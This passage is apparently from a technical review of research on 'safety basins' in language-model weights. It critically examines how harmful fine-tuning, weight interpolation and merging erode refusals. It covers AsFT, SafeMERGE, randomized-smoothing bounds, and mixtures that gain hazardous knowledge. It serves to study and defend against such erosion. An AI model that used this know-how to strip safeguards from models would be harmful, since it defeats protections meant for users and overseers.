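| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,820.83 | 725% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that common fine-tuning stays inside the basin, but one of their own examples falls outside it. A model distilled from DeepSeek's outputs is 358.99 from its starting point, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A larger problem is that the 250.99 figure describes random directions. The base model, which has had no alignment training, is only 26 from the aligned one, and the AdvBench run moved the model by 0.071 in a direction where safety collapses quickly. Both distances are well under 251, so a short distance is evidence of safety only if the direction is random.

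The distances also limit what the plots can show about the path between two models. If the points are 0.0005 apart, the first is about 590 times as far from the centre as the model fine-tuned on AdvBench, so the entire path from α = 0 to α = 1 lies before it. Every point except the centre in the plot for harmful fine-tuning would then be a model far beyond the fine-tuned one. It's striking that maths and coding survive at those distances while safety does not, but the plot can't show whether safety fell gradually or suddenly on the way to α = 1. For the longer Alpaca run, the first point is at about α = 13. Only the path to Qwen2.5-7B-1M, which ends near s = 0.0018, is long enough to contain several points.

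According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, one large step can take a model out of the basin, while many small updates might keep it inside. But small updates that keep pushing in the same harmful direction add up and will eventually take the model out, and these figures suggest that the distance may be short.

Chen and colleagues also argue that benign fine-tuning can do no more damage than random noise, because such training is meant to improve the model. Their experiments on a small GPT-2 model contradict this. The model began with a loss of 3.05 on text like its original training data, where a higher loss means worse prediction. Noise with s = 0.01 raised the loss to 3.13. Fine-tuning on C4, a collection of web text, raised it to 4.90 at a hundredth of that distance. Even if the difference in units is a misprint and the distances were equal, fine-tuning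 did far more damage.

The same experiments support a weaker claim, that training a model to withstand noise can reduce later forgetting. Chen and colleagues added noise to one copy's weights during training, and its loss after the same C4 fine-tuning was 3.37, compared with 4.90 for the ordinary model. A copy trained with mild dropout, which disturbs the signals inside the network, also withstood noise better than the ordinary model, but its loss after fine-tuning was higher, at 6.73. Resistance to noise therefore does not reliably predict resistance to fine-tuning, even on harmless text.

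### Harmful examples with and without safe ones

Peng and colleagues studied the fine-tuning direction without rescaling it, so α = 1 is the fine-tuned model. They trained all the weights of Llama-2-7B-chat for five passes over small sets of harmful examples. These are the Llama 2 runs from the test of VISAGE, with scores on the shorter prompt set added.

| Harmful training examples | ASR, first 80 prompts | ASR, all 520 prompts |
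|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.0% | 85.2% |
| 50 | 91.3% | 90.2% |
| 100 | 100.0% | 95.4% |

Most of the damage came from the first ten examples. The landscape plots use the 80-prompt test, which gave somewhat higher figures here than the full set.

Peng and colleagues then trained another copy on the same 100 harmful examples plus 100 examples of safe behaviour. Its ASR stayed at 0.2%. Vicuna-7B-v1.5 had an ASR of 1.3% after training on a similar mixture, compared with 96.7% after training on the harmful examples alone. The Llama copy that stayed safe had ten passes over 200 examples, four times as much training as the copy that became harmful. The paper doesn't compare how far the two copies moved, but the safe one probably moved at least as far, so the difference in safety is more likely due to direction than distance.

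To show both copies on one plot, Peng and colleagues use the plane that passes through them and the aligned model. Let d₁ be the weight difference for the harmful copy and d₂ the one for the copy with safe examples. Both runs started from the same model and shared half their data, so d₁ and d₂ probably point partly the same way. Drawing them as perpendicular axes would distort the distances between models. The Gram–Schmidt method removes the shared part from d₂:

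d̂₂ = d₂ − (d₁ᵀd₂ / ‖d₁‖²) d₁.

Peng and colleagues then stretch or shrink d̂₂ to the length of d₁, so that one unit means the same distance on both axes.

Suppose d₁ = (4, 0) and d₂ = (3, 2). The fraction in the formula is 12/16, or 0.75, and subtracting 0.75 × (4, 0) from d₂ leaves (0, 2). Rescaling this to a length of 4 gives (0, 4). The harmful copy is then at (1, 0) on the plot, and the second copy is at (0.75, 0.5), because 0.75 × (4, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 4) = (3, 2). Going straight up from the aligned model therefore leads towards whatever the second run changed that the first did not, and doesn't reach the second copy.

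On the real plane, the harmful run leaves the low-ASR region, while the mixed run ends inside it. Peng and colleagues also saved the model after each training pass and plotted these checkpoints by their position along the fine-tuning direction, though the training path between checkpoints may curve. They conclude that fine-tuning is safe as long as it stays in the basin, which is true by definition if the basin is just the region with low ASR. The more useful finding is that the safe region extends from the aligned model to a model trained on 100 harmful examples.

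### The narrow safety basin

*AsFT*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, tries to identify safe directions in advance. It starts with the alignment direction,

d_aligned = θ_aligned − θ_base,

where θ_base is the pre-trained model before alignment. Developers often release both versions, so anyone can calculate this without harmful data. For the harmful direction, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 10 to 500 harmful examples from four datasets and subtracted the aligned weights from the result.

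They then measured how far a model could move in each direction before it became unsafe.

| Model | Tolerated distance, alignment direction | Tolerated distance, harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-9B-It | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

*AsFT* uses the term "narrow safety basin" for a basin that is long in one direction and short in the other. The ratios are large in three model families, which is good evidence that harmful directions are dangerous. They are weaker evidence that the alignment direction is especially safe, because the comparison doesn't include random directions, which might tolerate equally large steps.

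Safety also depends on which way the model moves along the alignment direction. A step forwards amplifies the changes made by alignment training, while a full step backwards produces the base model, which lacks the safeguards. *AsFT* defines the tolerated distance as the largest acceptable step either forwards or backwards, so this distance could be large even if the safe range one way is much shorter.

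### Almost every direction is orthogonal

*AsFT* also relies on the angle between the harmful directions and the alignment direction. Their average cosine was 0.00063, which is very close to perpendicular. The figure for a random direction was 0.0085, and *AsFT* takes the difference as a sign that the alignment direction encodes something about safety.

The random value can't be right for whole models. For a random direction in n dimensions, the average size of the cosine with any fixed direction is

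√(2 / (πn)),

a formula that Peng and colleagues use too. Setting it equal to 0.0085 gives n ≈ 8,800, while Llama-2-7B has almost seven billion weights, for which the formula gives about 0.00001. One possible explanation is that 0.0085 is an average over single rows or columns of the weight matrices. These have 4,096 or 11,008 entries in this model, which would give cosines of 0.0125 and 0.0076. That is a guess, but a comparison between an average over short vectors and a cosine for the whole model would be meaningless.

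With the correct random value, the comparison reverses. The harmful directions have a cosine similarity of 0.00063 with the alignment direction, about 65 times what a random direction would have, if the 0.00063 covers all the weights. They are still nearly orthogonal to the alignment direction, but that doesn't indicate harmfulness, because in seven billion dimensions almost all directions are, including harmless ones.

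The small cosine shows that harmful fine-tuning makes a model unsafe without simply undoing alignment. Undoing alignment would move the model back towards the base model, and the cosine would be close to −1. Instead, almost none of the movement is along the line between the aligned and base models, so results from that line may not apply to harmful fine-tuning.

### What the penalty restrains

*AsFT* turns the idea into a training method by adding a penalty to the usual loss:

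L = L_task + λ ‖C_⊥ ΔW‖².

ΔW is the change that fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix, and C_⊥ removes the part of it that follows the alignment direction. The rest increases the loss, and λ sets how strongly. The researchers tested this penalty by mixing 10% harmful examples into 1,000 training examples for each of four tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news stories, solving maths problems and following general instructions. The table gives averages over the four tasks for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The harmful score is the percentage of responses that a judge model rates unsafe.

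| Method | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 35.50 | 63.10 |
| BEA: teaches safe answers to a hidden trigger | 17.05 | 62.36 |
| Safe LoRA: projects the finished update onto the alignment direction | 14.50 | 62.19 |
| SafeInstr: adds safety examples | 13.60 | 59.91 |
| Lisa: limits drift and trains on alignment data | 10.80 | 63.02 |
| *AsFT* | 6.90 | 65.63 |

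*AsFT* has the best average on both measures, and its headline gains of 7.60 and 3.44 points are relative to Safe LoRA. The accuracy gain is less certain because the results for the maths task conflict. The main results give 23.8% without the penalty and 26.0% with it at λ = 1, while a separate test of different λ values gives 26% without it and 23.8% with it, so one pair seems to be reversed. The harmful score for that task also differs between the two sets of results, at 14.4 in one and 3.2 in the other for the same λ.

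The method clearly reduces harm, but its success doesn't confirm the explanation. If C_⊥ removes only one direction out of billions, the penalty applies to almost the whole update and works much like a plain penalty on distance from the starting point in any direction.

*AsFT* in fact removes more than one direction, because it works on matrices. The difference between an aligned and a base matrix in Llama 2 has an effective rank of about 700, which means that roughly 700 independent directions account for most of it. To save computation, the method approximates the part to be removed as

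Ĉ_aligned = d dᵀ / ‖d‖_F,

where d is the alignment difference for one matrix and ‖d‖_F its length. If that length is spread evenly over 700 directions, Ĉ_aligned multiplies an update in any of them by ‖d‖_F/700. The whole of Qwen2.5-7B moved by only 26 during alignment, so for a single matrix of similar size the factor would be below 0.04. The penalty would then be less than a tenth weaker in these supposedly exempt directions than anywhere else. Uneven spreading would exempt some directions more, so this is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that *AsFT* is close to a plain distance penalty in practice.

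The other results fit this reading. As the penalty weight λ rose from 0 to 100 on the news task, the harmful score fell from 17.6 to 0.8 and accuracy eventually dropped from 84.3% to 74.5%. One would expect this if the penalty keeps the model near its starting point and, at high λ, stops it learning. When the researchers penalised movement in the alignment direction instead, the harmful score stayed high for every λ. They take this as support for the narrow basin, but a penalty on a tiny part of the update would have little effect whether or not the basin is narrow.

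Another version of the method uses harmful data to find harmful directions and steers training away from them. On the news task, it lowered the average harmful score from 14.80 to 9.04, while the original method lowered it to 3.20. Restraining almost every direction worked better than restraining only those identified as harmful. Comparing the method with a plain penalty on ‖ΔW‖², tuned to give the same task accuracy, would show whether the alignment direction contributes anything. None of the six comparison methods is such a penalty. Lisa comes closest, but it combines a penalty on weight changes with extra training on alignment data.

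*Safety Anchor*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that large models are so redundant that when a defence restricts changes to the weights, an attacker can find another way to produce harmful behaviour. This is a serious problem for methods that protect only a few directions, but less so for a penalty on all movement. Neither kind of penalty can stop someone who has the weights and trains without it, so *AsFT* is useful mainly to companies that fine-tune models for their customers.

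### What the width of the basin guarantees

Random scans can't find the worst direction, but they do put a limit on how bad it can be, at least for a model with noise added. Chen and colleagues derive the limit from randomized smoothing, a technique that researchers first developed to protect classifiers from hostile inputs. Instead of running the model with weights θ, one adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight and averages the safety score over many draws. Write p for this average at the aligned model, on a scale from 0 to 1. After any fine-tuning that moves the weights by a distance D, the noise-averaged score is at least

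Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The worst case for this bound is a landscape divided by a flat boundary, with every model safe on one side and unsafe on the other. If 99% of noisy copies are safe, the boundary must be 2.33σ from the aligned model, because a Gaussian variable stays below 2.33 standard deviations 99% of the time. If fine-tuning moves the model σ straight towards the boundary, the margin shrinks to 1.33σ and 91% of the noisy copies are still safe. The proof shows that no other landscape with the same p leaves a smaller fraction safe after a move of the same size.

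| Distance moved | Lower bound if p = 0.99 | Lower bound if p = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| σ | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| 2σ | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| 3σ | 0.25 | 0.04 |

Chen and colleagues also give a simpler bound, which is always looser. After a move of distance D, the score falls by at most D/(√(2π)σ), or about 0.40 for each σ moved. A score that starts at 0.99 is therefore only guaranteed to stay above about 0.59 after a move of σ.

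The noise has a typical length of σ√n, which is much longer than any distance in the table, but it moves the model by only about σ in any one direction. With σ = 0.003 and seven billion weights, the typical length is 251. A move of 0.009 in a single direction, about 28,000 times shorter, lowers the guarantee to 0.25.

For real fine-tuning, the bound is too weak to be useful. Chen and colleagues put the guaranteed radius at 0.01 and acknowledge that none of their fine-tuning runs falls within it. The shortest run they list, the harmful one on AdvBench, covered 0.071, or nearly 24σ, and at that distance the lower bound is effectively zero.

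They suggest enlarging the basin, because the guaranteed distance grows in proportion to σ if p stays the same. But to guarantee 0.91 for the AdvBench run, σ would have to be 0.071. That is more than three times the size of a typical weight, about 0.02, and the model would have to stay 99% safe under that much noise. The longer Alpaca run would need a σ of 3.14. Bigger models help only a little by comparison, since the basin of Qwen2.5 is nearly twice as large with 32 billion weights as with 7 billion.

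The guarantee also applies only to the noise-averaged model. To get it, a developer would have to add noise to the weights whenever the model runs, including after fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues report that a single draw of noise gives results similar to the average, and cite a theorem to support this. But the theorem assumes a limit on how fast the safety score can change with the weights, and a score that jumps when a response switches from refusal to compliance has no such limit. If someone fine-tunes the model and runs it without noise, the bound does not rule out a safety score of zero, however little the weights have changed.

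## Experiments that mix two models in varying proportions

Most of the scans in fine-tuning directions covered models far beyond the fine-tuned one, while sweeps of α cover the range between two real models. Some sweeps run between an aligned model and a fine-tuned copy, and others between an aligned model and the pre-trained base model it came from. For sweeps to the base model, α here is the base model's share, so the aligned model is still at α = 0, although the papers usually put the base model at α = 0.

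### From Llama 2's chat model to its base

Peng and colleagues developed their random scans from a sweep between Llama-2-7B-chat and the pre-trained Llama-2-7B. The sweep used the same 80 AdvBench requests and refusal phrases as the random scans, with 20 steps along the line through the two models. If those steps cover only the stretch between the models, the mixing proportion changes by about 0.05 per step. Because the two models expect different input formats, the researchers ran the sweep twice, once with plain text and once with the chat model's template.

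ASR was much lower at the chat end in both runs. With the chat template, it also stayed level for some distance around the chat model, which led the researchers to look for basins in random directions. The base end of that curve is harder to interpret because some of the base model's apparent refusals were repetitions of the system prompt. ASR in the middle of the curve is therefore poor evidence of how refusal fades.

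Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, looked inside the network along the same line. They used a set of 500 safe and unsafe instructions and recorded the activations, the signals that each layer passes on. For each layer they found the average activation for safe prompts, μ_safe, and for unsafe ones, μ_unsafe. A prompt x with activation a(x) then gets the score

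τ(x) = ‖a(x) − μ_unsafe‖ − ‖a(x) − μ_safe‖.

A prompt's τ is its distance from the unsafe average minus its distance from the safe average, so a prompt at distances of 5 and 3 has τ = 2. A layer separates safe prompts from unsafe ones if τ is mostly positive for the safe prompts and mostly negative for the unsafe ones. Jain and colleagues tested mixtures from the base model to the chat model in steps of 0.1, then continued past the chat model by half that total distance. The separation grew with the chat model's share, including past the chat model.

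This line combines instruction training with safety training, since the base model can neither follow instructions reliably nor refuse. To isolate safety training, Jain and colleagues also trained a small transformer on an artificial language in which certain pairings of task and text count as unsafe. The model first learned to follow instructions, and then to answer unsafe inputs with an empty response. They mixed the models from before and after this second stage in steps of one quarter, and the separation again grew along the line. They also tested a line from a copy with weaker safety training to one with stronger safety training. Along it, the success rate of simulated jailbreaks fell slowly while accuracy on safe inputs stayed steady.

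As the separation between harmful and harmless prompts grows, ASR could fall gradually or abruptly. It might fall abruptly if the model distinguishes the prompts a little better at each step but starts refusing only once the difference is large enough.

### Toxicity and hazardous knowledge

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, mixed base and instruct models to reduce the overconfidence that alignment training causes. They found that restoring a share of the base model brings confidence closer to accuracy. To check whether mixing reduced safety, they tested Google's Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, varying the proportion of base to instruct for each model in steps of 0.1. They used ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups, on which a higher score is safer. They also used WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for biological,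 chemical and cyber attacks, on which a lower score is safer.

| α (share of base) | Gemma, ToxiGen | Qwen, ToxiGen | Gemma, WMDP | Qwen, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (instruct) | 86.4 | 82.8 | 56.4 | 58.4 |
| 0.1 | 58.2 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 62.1 |
| 0.2 | 58.1 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 62.2 |
| 0.3 | 54.6 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 45.9 | 58.2 | 58.7 | 62.3 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.5 | 58.8 | 62.1 |
| 0.6 | 43.3 | 57.8 | 58.6 | 61.5 |
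| 0.7 | 43.2 | 58.0 | 57.8 | 60.8 |
| 0.8 | 43.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 | 60.7 |
| 0.9 | 43.2 | 59.3 | 57.2 | 60.8 |
| 1 (base) | 43.2 | 60.3 | 56.2 | 60.8 |

Gemma's instruct model scores 43 points higher than its base model on ToxiGen, but 28 of those points disappear in the first tenth of the interpolation path. The score then stays level until 0.2 of the way along, falls to the base model's level by 0.5 and remains there. Qwen's whole advantage disappears in the first tenth. WMDP scores change little by comparison.

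The sharp ToxiGen drop right beside the aligned model may not reflect a change in harmful behaviour. Hu and colleagues describe ToxiGen as a test of toxic generation, but they ran their evaluations with the LM Evaluation Harness, a common software package. In its standard version of ToxiGen, the model judges whether a given statement is hateful. Gemma's scores fit that version, since all six models from α = 0.5 to the base score within 0.1 of each other, as they would if each gave the same answer to every statement. If Hu and colleagues did use that version, the drop reflects a lost ability to recognise hate speech or to answer a yes-or-no question sensibly. Neither this version of ToxiGen nor WMDP measures refusal.

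Other scores for the same Gemma model change much more evenly. On IFEval, which checks whether a response follows explicit instructions on things like length and format, the instruct model scores 77.1% and the base 19.4%. The mixture at 0.1 scores 76.2%, and those at 0.2 and 0.5 score 67.1% and 47.5%. On a hard general-knowledge exam, calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) is 0.533 for the instruct model and 0.024 for the base. At the midpoint it is 0.265, close to the 0.279 that a straight line would give.

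Those IFEval and calibration figures come from spherical interpolation (SLERP), which follows an arc between the two models instead of a straight line. The interpolation method isn't given for the safety table, but the choice hardly matters for models this close together. The Euclidean distance between the weights of the base and aligned versions of Qwen2.5-7B is 26. With a typical weight magnitude of about 0.02, the arc is at most about 0.05 from the straight line.

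### Averaging a fine-tuned model back towards its parent

Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusals, and averaging the model's weights with those of its aligned parent can repair this without safety data or further training. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, fine-tuned three aligned models on four tasks with LoRA adapters, then averaged each result with its parent at values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. They used the WildGuard classifier to score harmfulness on AdvBench and on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests.

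They chose the coefficient that gave the best task performance on held-out data, without looking at safety. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over three training runs. Each cell lists the results for the aligned model, the fine-tuned model and the model made by averaging the two, in that order.

| Training task | Task score | AdvBench ASR (%) | HEx-PHI ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
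| Reasoning | 61.3 / 67.8 / 69.2 | 0.0 / 4.3 / 0.6 | 1.2 / 12.4 / 6.4 |
| Medical advice | 0.524 / 0.571 / 0.574 | 0.0 / 30.1 / 0.3 | 1.2 / 38.9 / 4.1 |
| Writing code | 71.6 / 74.2 / 75.3 | 0.0 / 2.3 / 0.7 | 1.2 / 11.7 / 4.3 |
| Using software tools | 0.898 / 0.899 / 0.927 | 0.0 / 0.8 / 0.8 | 1.2 / 3.5 / 2.4 |

Averaging removed most of the added harmfulness on the first three tasks and improved the task score on all four. If the task gain and the added harmfulness both changed in proportion to α, undoing part of the fine-tuning would remove the same share of each. Instead, the task gain must come early on the path, or even peak there, while much of the harmfulness comes later.

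The paper plots the results for each coefficient but does not list which one it chose for each row. The medical figures still show that AdvBench ASR rises slowly at first along this path. The smallest tested share of the fine-tuned model was 0.1. If ASR rose in a straight line from 0 to 30.1%, it would be 3.0% at that share and higher at every other tested point, but the chosen averages had an ASR of 0.3%.

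Harmfulness then seems to rise quickly. Farn and colleagues also applied SLERP to the medical models, again choosing the coefficient by task performance. The resulting mixtures scored 0.579 on the task, almost the same as with straight averaging, but had an ASR of 5.8% on AdvBench and 24.3% on HEx-PHI. An adapter trained this briefly probably moves the weights very little, so SLERP and straight averaging should give nearly identical models at the same α. SLERP's best score on the held-out data therefore probably came at a larger α. If so, a change in α that barely affected task performance multiplied harmfulness on HEx-PHI by six, and a developer who tunes only for task performance could end up with either the safer or the more harmful model.

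These experiments used only harmless fine-tuning data. They show that averaging can undo accidental damage to refusals, but for a model trained on harmful examples, safety could change differently with the mixing proportion.

### Averaging only some of the layers

The share α can differ between layers. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, average only the layers of a fine-tuned model that a test marks as unsafe, leaving most of the model unchanged. They average these layers with those of a copy of the aligned parent that has had extra training on refusals, rather than with the parent itself. The best results came with a fine-tuned share of 0.6 to 0.9 in the averaged layers. Giving the safer copy a larger share reduced both harmfulness and task performance.

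The table covers models fine-tuned on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In each cell, the first figure is maths accuracy and the second is the percentage of harmful responses on the DirectHarm benchmark. The whole-model column gives results for Djuhera and colleagues' version of the averaging method from Farn and colleagues.

| Model | Aligned | Fine-tuned | Whole-model merge | *SafeMERGE* |
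|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 22.7 / 5.0 | 27.4 / 27.8 | 25.9 / 9.5 | 27.0 / 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.8 / 11.3 | 78.2 / 28.3 | 77.1 / 13.5 | 78.5 / 8.8 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 58.4 / 18.2 | 70.1 / 25.3 | 69.3 / 17.4 | 72.9 / 8.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 54.6 / 14.2 | 77.0 / 22.1 | 65.7 / 17.7 | 78.4 / 10.1 |

*SafeMERGE* does better than whole-model merging on both measures for all four models, but part of its advantage must come from using a safety-trained model that is much safer than the aligned parent. For Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, the extra safety training cuts harmful responses from 18.2% to 6.8%, and the merged model's 8.2% lies between that and the fine-tuned model's 25.3%. The whole-model method may also differ from the original. Djuhera and colleagues write it as the fine-tuned weights plus half the instruct weights, which would make every weight about 1.5 times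 too large if they applied it literally.

The test for unsafe layers gives an update that exactly undoes a layer's alignment the same score as one that reinforces it. The test uses the same matrix as *AsFT*, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where V is the difference between the layer's aligned and base weights, and calculates the cosine between the fine-tuning update ΔW and CΔW. A layer counts as unsafe if the cosine is below a threshold, usually about 0.7. Reversing the sign of ΔW also reverses the sign of CΔW, so the cosine stays the same. Djuhera and colleagues describe a low cosine as a sign that an update may oppose the alignment direction, but the test can detect only updates that are unrelated to that direction. This may be enough in practice, because harmful fine-tuning is nearly perpendicular to alignment.

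Averaging as few as eight layers reduced harmfulness substantially, and raising the threshold to average more layers improved safety further. For Llama 2, the best setting changed 28 of the 64 adapter layers. Because some layers are at α = 1 and others at, for example, 0.8, the resulting model is not on the straight line between the two models being mixed.

### Steady changes in style

Sweeps of behaviours unrelated to safety suggest which curve shapes are normal. In *Continuous Language Model Interpolation yields Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2025) fine-tuned pairs of LoRA adapters for Llama-2-7B towards opposite extremes of five style attributes, such as politeness. They mixed each pair, had the mixtures continue each of 1,000 story prompts three times, and scored the results from 0 to 1 with a classifier trained on that attribute.

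Politeness, formality and simplicity changed linearly with α. Sentiment and humour also changed smoothly, but they changed little near either endpoint. Beyond the endpoints, scores stayed predictable to about α = −1 and α = 2. Past those values, the scores became erratic and the text deteriorated.

Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis also compared the mixtures with models trained on mixed data. For a mixture at α = 0.3, the comparison model was trained on text that was 30% one kind and 70% the other. The scores of the two kinds of model differed by an average of 0.006 for formality, 0.105 for humour and 0.051 across all five attributes. In these cases, averaging the weights had much the same effect on style as mixing the training data.

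These results don't imply that refusal should change as steadily. A slightly more formal story gets a slightly higher score from the classifier, but each response is either a success or a failure when measuring ASR.

### Three stages between instruct and thinking models

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) mixed instruct models, which answer directly, with thinking models, which first write out a long chain of reasoning, in *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, which appeared at the ACL conference in 2026. They counted the responses that contained the special marker a thinking model uses to close its reasoning. This measure is a closer parallel to refusal because a response either contains the marker or lacks it.

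The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B, with the instruct model at α = 0 and the thinking model at α = 1. The first three measures come from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with 64 attempts at each problem. The last column is accuracy on IFEval.

| α | Responses with the marker | Average accuracy, AIME | Tokens per response, AIME | Accuracy, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 46.6% | 15,097 | 83.5% |
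| 0.2 | 0.0% | 52.2% | 16,794 | 79.7% |
| 0.4 | 1.4% | 55.8% | 12,448 | 70.2% |
| 0.5 | 59.6% | 62.5% | 11,189 | 68.8% |
| 0.6 | 100.0% | 71.0% | 12,681 | 85.9% |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 80.5% | 17,574 | 86.9% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 80.4% | 22,813 | 86.6% |

Wu and colleagues divide the path into three stages. Up to α = 0.4, the marker is almost absent, but the share of AIME problems the model solves at least once in 64 attempts rises from 76.7% to 90.0%. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the marker goes from rare to universal. After 0.6, responses keep getting longer, but accuracy levels off by about α = 0.8. The middle stage runs from 0.5 to 0.8 for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, and from 0.4 to 0.8 between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1.

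Average accuracy on AIME rises fairly steadily, from 46.6% at α = 0 to 80.5% at α = 0.8, without a jump like the one in the marker. Two measurements of the same models on the same problems can therefore change quite differently as α increases.

The marker count also exaggerates how suddenly reasoning appears. In one published response, the mixture at 0.4 reasons at length about which of three phrases to choose, then prints a marker meant for calling software tools and gives its answer. This counts as a response without thinking. Some of the jump after 0.4 must come from the mixtures starting to print the right marker for reasoning they were already writing out.

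Misplaced markers might also explain why IFEval accuracy falls to 68.8% in the middle of the path, nearly 15 points below the worse endpoint. If the end-of-thinking marker is missing, a program that removes everything before it would leave the reasoning in the answer, which would then break instructions about length or format. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' explanation that the longer responses break length limits.

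The α at which the switch occurs depends on the prompts as well as the models. With Qwen3-30B-A3B at α = 0.55, the marker appears in 1.5% of responses on AIME, but in 34.2% on IFEval and 34.8% on a set of graduate-level science questions. At 0.6 the figures are 48.1%, 74.3% and 90.1%. If refusal behaves similarly, a mixture could still refuse one category of harmful request while complying with another. A single benchmark would then show where the switch occurs only for its own mix of requests.

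As with *SafeMERGE*, selected parts of the network have most of the effect. When Wu and colleagues set α to 0.8 in the last two-thirds of Qwen3-4B's layers and kept the rest at 0, every AIME response still had the marker. Mixing only the first two-thirds left the marker in 48% of responses, and mixing any single third left it in at most 31%. Mixing every layer but leaving out the feed-forward parts, which process each token separately, cut the share of responses with the marker to 0.68%. Leaving out the attention parts, which carry information between tokens, barely changed it.

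### How step size changes the curve

The Qwen3-4B results show how easily the choice of steps can mislead. With only the two endpoints and the midpoint, the share of AIME responses with the marker would be 0%, 59.6% and 99.9%, which looks like a nearly straight line. In steps of 0.2, it would be 0%, 0%, 1.4%, 100%, 99.9% and 99.9%, which looks like a vertical jump. Together, the two sets show a steep rise over a measurable part of the path. The choice of steps can also hide some features entirely. Testing IFEval only at 0, 0.6 and 1 would show accuracy rising from 83.5% to 86.6% but miss the large dip between 0 and 0.6.

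The table from Hu and colleagues also doesn't show how abrupt the ToxiGen drop is, because the drop falls between two neighbouring measurements, at α = 0 and α = 0.1. Gemma's score could have fallen by those 28 points evenly, at 2.8 for each 0.01 increase in α, or all at once, for example at α = 0.03.

A step of 0.1 can also cover a large distance in weight space. Between the base and aligned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, that step has a length of 2.6, about ten times the length of the whole path to the more lightly trained Alpaca copy in the previous section.

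Locating a sharp change with equal steps takes more tests than necessary. When two neighbouring points differ greatly, one can instead test the midpoint and repeat with whichever half contains the change. Four such tests narrow an interval of 0.1 to about 0.006. This works well for a single change, but if the curve rises and falls several times, it may find only one of the changes. It is safer to sweep evenly first and then test more closely around each large difference.

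### Is every mixture at least as safe as the base model?

Hu and colleagues argue that the base model is a "Safety Floor" and that any mixture of it with the instruct model is "inherently at least as safe". If H(θ) is the harmfulness of a model with weights θ, the claim is that

H(θ(α)) ≤ H(θ_base) for every α between 0 and 1.

Interpolating between two harmless models can produce a harmful one. In the two-weight toy network from the first section, the weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) both give an output of 0 for an input of 1, but their average, (1, 1), gives 1. If an output above 0.5 counts as harmful, only the midpoint of these three models is harmful.

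The safety table contains exceptions to the claim. All nine Gemma mixtures score higher on the hazardous-knowledge exam than either endpoint, at 57.2 to 58.8 compared with 56.2 for the base model and 56.4 for the instruct model. Six of the nine Qwen mixtures also score above both endpoints on this exam. On ToxiGen, all nine Qwen mixtures score below both endpoints.

On ToxiGen, the mixtures score only 1.0 to 2.5 points below the base, and a score of 60% on a thousand questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The nine results are also not independent, because neighbouring mixtures have similar weights and answer the same questions. The Gemma result on WMDP is more convincing, because that exam has more than 3,000 questions and the scores rise and then fall smoothly as α increases. It also agrees with the paper's main finding, that mixtures can be more accurate than both parents.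 On the general-knowledge exam, Gemma scores 42.4% as a base model and 39.8% as an instruct model, but 44.3% at α = 0.6. A mixture that recalls more science in general will probably also recall more hazardous material.

Farn and colleagues' refusal results also include averages of an aligned model and its fine-tuned copy that are less safe than both. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had an attack success rate on HEx-PHI of 9.09% before fine-tuning on tool use and 8.08% after, while the average of the two models had a rate of 9.39%. The average's excess over the aligned model is equivalent to one extra harmful answer in 330. Other averages in the same table are slightly safer than both endpoints, so this looks like chance. Reported sweeps therefore show clearly that a mixture can have more knowledge of dangerous material than either parent, but not that it can refuse less than both.

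Hu and colleagues' second argument is that a mixture adds no new risk because the base model is already public. This argument is about what people can obtain, so it could be true even if some mixtures are less safe. But a base model is awkward to misuse because it follows instructions poorly. The Gemma mixture at α = 0.1 follows them almost as well as the instruct model and has more hazardous knowledge than either parent. If it also refused less than the instruct model, which the tests did not measure, it could be more useful to an attacker than the base model. Anyone with both public models could make this mixture, so publishing it would add little to what a determined attacker can get. If a company replaces its instruct model with a better-calibrated mixture, though, the right comparison is with the instruct model, which its users would otherwise have had.

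## Training runs compared with the straight line

Fine-tuning changes the weights a little at each step, and researchers can save copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints, and test them as they would any mixture. The training run and the straight line both start at the aligned model and end at the fine-tuned one, but they may have no other model in common. A sudden or gradual loss of safety along one path therefore doesn't prove that safety declines the same way along the other.

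A plot of safety across training checkpoints can differ from a plot along the straight line even if the run follows the line exactly. Checkpoint plots usually show training steps on the horizontal axis, and some steps move the weights farther than others because the gradient and the learning rate change. If a run covers half its distance in a tenth of its steps, a gradual change along that half of the line will look like a jump.

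### What projection hides

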